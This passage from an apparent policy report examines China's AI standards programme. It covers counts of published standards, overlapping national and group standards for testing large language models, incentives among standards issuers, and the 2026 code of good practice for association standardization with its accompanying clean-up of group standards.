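| July 2025 | 83 national and 197 industry standards | Standards in the national AI framework, apparently including unpublished ones |
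| December 2025 | 136 national and 208 industry standards | Standards in the framework, including planned ones |
| November 2026 | 78 international standards | Standards whose drafting China leads |

The first count is the best guide to progress toward the target of more than 50 new national and industry standards. It totals 136 published standards, but some are older than the guidelines, such as a 2022 national standard on knowledge graphs. The December count also includes a figure of 136, but that figure covers only national standards, both published and planned, so a reader comparing the two counts could easily mistake planned standards for published ones.

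The two SESEC reports on SC42 list 11 national AI standards with numbers from 2025. This is a minimum, because the reports are incomplete and contain little about industry standards. At the end of 2025, MIIT/TC1 had 22 standards awaiting final approval, and in August 2026 MIIT announced the series on large-model platforms that CAICT had led. China has probably published more than 50 standards since June 2024, but confirming this would require a full list.

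The agencies' target of more than 1,000 companies taking part in promoting and applying AI standards is harder to check. SC42 and MIIT/TC1 together have about 1,400 memberships, but many organisations may belong to both. Joining a committee also doesn't show that a company uses the committee's standards.

The international target was low, requiring only that China take part in writing at least 20 standards. By July 2025 China was leading nine of the 81 AI standards in the joint ISO and IEC subcommittee, according to CESI, and 96 of the 100 in the ITU group on AI for multimedia. Together these make 105, more than the national total of 78 in November 2026. The later total may leave out finished standards or some of the ITU's work.

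China's lead also depends heavily on the organisation. It dominates the ITU group, where CAICT has been active, but in the ISO and IEC subcommittee the European Union led 31 standards to China's nine. By December 2025 China's total in the subcommittee had risen to 11, with six published and five still in development. CESI's experts serve as convenor and secretary of its working group on computational methods.

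## Where the issuers' standards overlap and how they compete

At least four Chinese organisations have written or run general tests for large language models. In 2025 SAC issued a national standard, while CESA and the Internet Society of China, which represents the internet industry, issued group standards. AIIA was already running its "Fangsheng" benchmark.

### Four tests for language models

The national standard, GB/T 45288.2-2025 (*人工智能 大模型 第2部分*), was published and took effect on 28 February 2025. CESI heads a list of more than 70 drafters, which also includes Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Tencent and Tsinghua University. According to the introduction, Chinese and foreign organisations had produced more than a hundred large models and rankings, and users found it hard to judge the products.

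The standard covers 46 tasks for text, images and sound, and 17 of them apply to text models. A text model starts with 12 basic tasks, such as answering questions, translating and summarising. If it passes, it goes on to five advanced ones: understanding long texts, solving mathematical problems, explaining code, writing code and producing structured data. The standard sets no pass mark, so each tester has to choose one.

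Each ability needs at least 200 test items, which makes at least 3,400 for a text model. The tester runs them three times and averages the results. Where a question has a correct answer, the usual score is accuracy, the share of items the model gets right. Accuracy can mislead when one answer is much more common than the others. If 95 of 100 emails are harmless, a model that calls all of them harmless is 95% accurate but finds no spam. For some tasks the standard also uses the F1 score:

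F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In the email example, precision is the share of emails marked as spam that really are spam, and recall is the share of all spam that the model finds. Summaries and other open-ended answers have no single correct version, so people rate them from one to five, overall and on eight criteria such as relevance, truthfulness and harm. Another large model may rate the answers if people review its ratings.

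The Internet Society of China published T/ISC 0076-2025 (*人工智能 大规模预训练模型总体技术要求及评估方法*), which sets general requirements and evaluation methods for large pretrained models, on 14 March 2025, two weeks after the national standard. China Mobile heads its 22 drafters. MIIT's two institutes worked on different general tests, CAICT on this one and CESI on the national standard.

T/ISC 0076 also sets requirements for the hardware, data and software around a model. Its tests cover understanding, generation, reasoning and safety. The safety tests cover resistance to attacks, stability, fairness and traceability, but many of their items only record whether the model supports a feature. The tester weights the tasks by importance and combines the results into a total. The standard does not fix the weights, so two testers can give the same model different totals.

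An appendix lists public data sets for testers. One of them, C-Eval, has 13,948 multiple-choice questions in Chinese on 52 subjects. Public questions save work, but developers can train their models on them. Under the national standard, testers should combine public data with data they make themselves and update both regularly.

T/CESA 1436.1-2025 followed in November 2025. CESA's list does not include the standard's drafters or scoring rules. The title contains a brand name, Huiju Zhiping (慧聚智评), which suggests that the standard belongs to a testing programme.

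Fangsheng is a working test system. According to SESEC, by November 2024 it had 260 data sets with 5.5 million test items, and AIIA had assembled more than 60 open and closed models to test. The alliance had built a competition platform for the parts of a test that need human judgement, and another platform to display the results. SESEC does not explain how AIIA calculates the scores.

CAS may have a standard for testing language models, but neither the national standard nor T/ISC 0076 lists one among its normative references. The nearest known match is T/CAS 380, which covers evaluating and improving associations' standards work and does not cover AI models. *团体标准化良好行为评价规范* (2024), a draft for judging issuers, cites T/CAS 380.

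In the table, a dash marks a point that CESA's list or SESEC's report leaves open.

| | Date | Drafters | What it measures | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GB/T 45288.2 | 28 February 2025 | More than 70, led by CESI | Understanding and generation | Average of three runs; human ratings from 1 to 5 |
| T/ISC 0076 | 14 March 2025 | 22, led by China Mobile | Understanding, generation, reasoning, safety | Weighted total; human ratings from 1 to 5 |
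| T/CESA 1436.1 | November 2025 | — | Several abilities of language models | — |
| Fangsheng | In use by November 2024 | AIIA | Abilities of large models, with 260 data sets | — |
| T/CAS | No known counterpart | | | |

### Duplication and specialisation

Part of T/ISC 0076 duplicates the national standard. Seven of its nine text tasks have the same names as national ones. The descriptions of the human ratings match almost word for word, including an odd rule that gives an answer missing 60% of the information three out of five for completeness. Seven organisations, including China Mobile and Baidu, helped draft both standards, and five personal names appear on both lists of drafters. The Internet Society may have copied the national text, or both texts may come from an older draft. Either way, a developer who has run one test on a model learns little from the shared part of the other.

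The safety tests and the hardware and software requirements are real additions, as is an appendix that works through the test of a model for the telecommunications industry, an obvious interest of China Mobile's. T/CESA 1436.1 seems to cover the same topics as the national standard, but its description is too short to show how much it duplicates. Fangsheng has a different role because it supplies questions and runs tests, and in principle it could apply the national method.

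Specialisation is clearer in standards for particular industries. The China Society of Automotive Engineers drafted *车载智能座舱大模型交互意图理解与执行能力测试评价方法* (2025), a test of whether an in-car model understands what people want and carries it out. A general language test would not check whether the model carries out the request. Three associations in Sichuan and Chongqing published *大语言模型金融领域应用评测指南* (2025), a guide to testing language models for banks and other financial companies. CESA has a test for models in the power industry, including ones that work with images and time series.

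Even in industry-specific work, AIIA has projects on similar subjects. Its planned specifications, as listed by SESEC, include AI in car cabins, the evaluation of AI in finance, and large models for power generation. The titles don't show how much the content overlaps, but they suggest that dividing the work by industry has only moved some of the competition into individual industries.

### What the issuers compete for

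Issuers need companies to draft standards, because companies bring engineers, data and future users. In return, the companies get their names on the standard. That credit is valuable enough to attract fraud. In August 2026 the national committee for data standards warned that impostors were using its name to sell places on drafting lists, as 新京报 reported in *全国数标委发布声明* (2026). This case is evidence that companies want the credit, but it concerns national standards and doesn't show how issuers of AI group standards behave.

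Fees are a better documented incentive. The May 2026 draft of the new code would ban fees for participation, signatures and numbers. It would also stop issuers from collecting the money through a third party as "consulting fees" or "commissioned research fees" (SESEC's translation). Such a specific ban suggests that officials had seen the practice. In June 2026, twelve scientific societies, including CAS, pledged not to profit from writing group standards or charge improper fees (高, 2026, *12家科技社团发起团体标准高质量发展行动倡议*). Neither document accuses CAS, CCSA, AIIA or CESA of charging such fees.

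The draft still lets issuers raise money in other ways, through membership dues, donations and payments for government work. It mentions voluntary donations from organisations that take part in a project, so a company that wants influence could donate, though the issuer would have to report the income and spending for each standard.

Testing and certification can also bring in business. The draft requires issuers to set up voluntary schemes for checking products against their standards, and lets them authorise other organisations to do the checking. AIIA has the most visible testing work of the four associations and has already assessed models that write code. SESEC gives no figures for AIIA's income from tests, so AIIA's financial interest is inferred from the services it offers.

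Issuers probably also compete for official adoption of their standards. This is an inference from the rules on conversion, under which the state chooses only one standard on a subject. Subjects covered by CESA's standards have reached the national level several times, and AIIA has taken projects to CCSA and the ITU.

An issuer can also gain when another issuer cites its work. T/ISC 0076 requires users to follow parts of two AIIA specifications, one on data handling and one on trustworthy models. Their numbers begin with "AIIA/PG" rather than the "T/" that marks a group standard. The citation makes those parts of AIIA's text part of a group standard, whether or not the alliance can issue one itself. The draft code would forbid citing documents that the public cannot obtain, so AIIA would have to keep the specifications publicly available.

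### Arguments for and against many issuers

The best argument for having many issuers is speed. AIIA's specification on trustworthy large models dates from 2022, three years before the national standard on testing. 中国科技网 reported that new technologies often get a group standard first, which can later become an industry or national standard. A poor requirement does less damage in a group standard because nobody has to adopt it. Having several tests also makes it harder for a developer to tune a model to just one.

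But this account doesn't fit the general tests for language models well. The national standard came first, and the Internet Society and CESA followed within nine months, so they weren't trying out ideas for it. The account works better for cars and finance, where issuers can find out what a test needs before SAC or a ministry decides whether to write its own.

Where standards overlap, developers may have to take several similar tests for different customers. Buyers then have to compare scores based on different questions and weights. In *A Standardized Framework for Evaluating Language Quality of Chinese Large Language Models*, Zhong and Li call the evaluation of Chinese models fragmented and too focused on benchmarks.

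Quality is uneven too. The notes to the draft code, published in English as SESEC's *Code of Good Practice for Association Standardization* (2026), describe group standards as "many but not refined" and "fast but not good", and attribute this to irregular procedures, unscientific content and too little participation. T/ISC 0076 contains a small error that a careful review should have caught. It uses the same sentence to define fine-tuning (the further training of an existing model) and the whole system around a model.

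### How issuers coordinate

CCSA and MIIT divide some of the work on AI. SESEC reported in July 2025 that CCSA's committee TC602 does the early work with companies, while MIIT/TC1 prepares industry standards for the ministry to approve. This arrangement gives a proposal a clear path and makes it less likely that both committees write the same text. It does not bind CESA, CAS or the Internet Society, so it could not have prevented the overlap in general language tests.

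Issuers also publish standards together. The financial guide from Sichuan and Chongqing is one text with a separate number from each of three associations. CESA published a standard for liquid-cooled servers with the Global Computing Consortium in the same way. Joint publication prevents competing texts, but it can inflate the count of standards if each association counts the text as its own.

The draft code encourages issuers to draft standards jointly and recognize each other's standards, under written agreements on costs, copyright and responsibilities. It would also require an issuer to compare a proposal with existing standards before approving it. That check could matter more than a general promise to cooperate, because it comes before companies have spent months drafting a standard.

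### The new code for issuers

The new code, GB/T 20004-2026, replaces a 2016 guide and a 2018 evaluation standard. SAMR and SAC issued it on 28 September 2026, according to 卢, and the press reported its approval on 10 October. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. It is a recommended standard, but issuers need to meet it to have their own standards converted. At a November meeting, officials told issuers to check their work against the code before it takes effect and to withdraw or revise standards that fall short.

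The drafters finished the draft on 28 May 2026, less than seven weeks after their first meeting on 10 April. In July, ANSI (2026), the American standards institute, asked its members for comments to send to SAMR. The table compares the draft with press reports on the final code.

| Point | Draft of May 2026 | Reports on the final code |
|---|---|---|
| Field of work | The issuer's registered business scope | The scope in its charter or registration |
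| Proposals | More than three members take part | At least three member organisations take the lead |
| Mandatory standards | Group standards may not set lower requirements | Group standards may not conflict with them |
| Fair competition | A list of forbidden content | No content that harms fair competition |
| Duplication | At most 30% of the core technical content | Not mentioned |
| Fees for participation, signatures and numbers | Forbidden | Not mentioned |

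The draft is therefore the only source for the cap on duplication and the ban on fees. Both may well be in the final code, which 中国科技网 reported sets minimum requirements in five areas, beginning with business scope and technical requirements. The draft's foreword lists new basic requirements in the same order, followed by duplication and funding. These two are therefore probably among the final five, but the 30% limit and the wording on fees remain unconfirmed.

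The draft's cap on duplication could be hard to apply. One clause says duplication in core technical content "shall not" exceed 30%, while another uses the weaker "should not" and excludes cited content. Neither explains how to measure the percentage. In T/ISC 0076, the clearest duplication is in an informative appendix, so an issuer could argue that it is not core content. But the cap would give issuers a reason to cite the national test and write only new material.

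CAS helped write the draft as one of eight organisations named as main drafters, with the China National Institute of Standardization leading the work. The eight also include SAMR and the China Society of Automotive Engineers, but not CCSA, AIIA or CESA. According to SESEC's translation of the notes, the drafters used CAS's own practice as a model. CAS thus had a chance to shape rules that its competitors must follow. The notes don't specify which clauses it influenced, and they attribute the chapter on general requirements to two people without giving their employers.

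The rule that issuers must stay within their registered fields probably restricts CAS less than the others. CESA would have to connect a new standard to electronics, while an association whose field is standardization could claim almost any subject. This largely depends on the wording of CAS's registration, and a regulator could read "standardization" more narrowly, as the methods and management of standards work.

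Other clauses may limit CAS more. The draft requires an issuer to have the technical ability to write standards in its field and forbids outsourcing the drafting. It also recommends that the issuer have at least three full-time standards staff and that its members have influence in the industry. For a test of language models, CAS would need experts in AI as well as in standards.

According to 央广网's *团体标准有新规！《团体标准化 良好行为规范》国标发布* (2026), the final code also contains indicators and rules for evaluating issuers. Under the draft, registered issuers would have to assess themselves and upload the results to the national platform. Buyers could then compare issuers as well as standards, though a self-assessment is weaker evidence than an outside assessment.

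### Withdrawals in the pilot regions

SAMR had already begun to remove standards. The trial clean-up of early 2026 removed 6,671 group standards in Zhejiang, Jiangsu, Shandong, Guangdong and Chongqing. It covered group standards in general, and 中国科技网 does not report how many concerned AI. The total is about 5% of all the group standards published in China by August, but the share within the five regions must be higher.

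The number of registered issuers also fell, from 8,415 at the end of 2025 to 8,048 at the end of August 2026. The clean-up may explain part of the decline, but some associations could have closed or left the platform for other reasons. The cumulative number of group standards rose by more than 8,500 over the same eight months.

SAMR plans a nationwide campaign called "Renewal" (焕新). Zhu Xianghua, who led the drafting of the code, said in a report by the state broadcaster CCTV that issuers that neglect quality will have to improve or may disappear, while careful ones will have more room to grow. The twelve societies that signed the June pledge, including CAS, have promised to review every standard they published more than three years ago. Most AI standards are newer than that, so the pledge will cover few of them at first.
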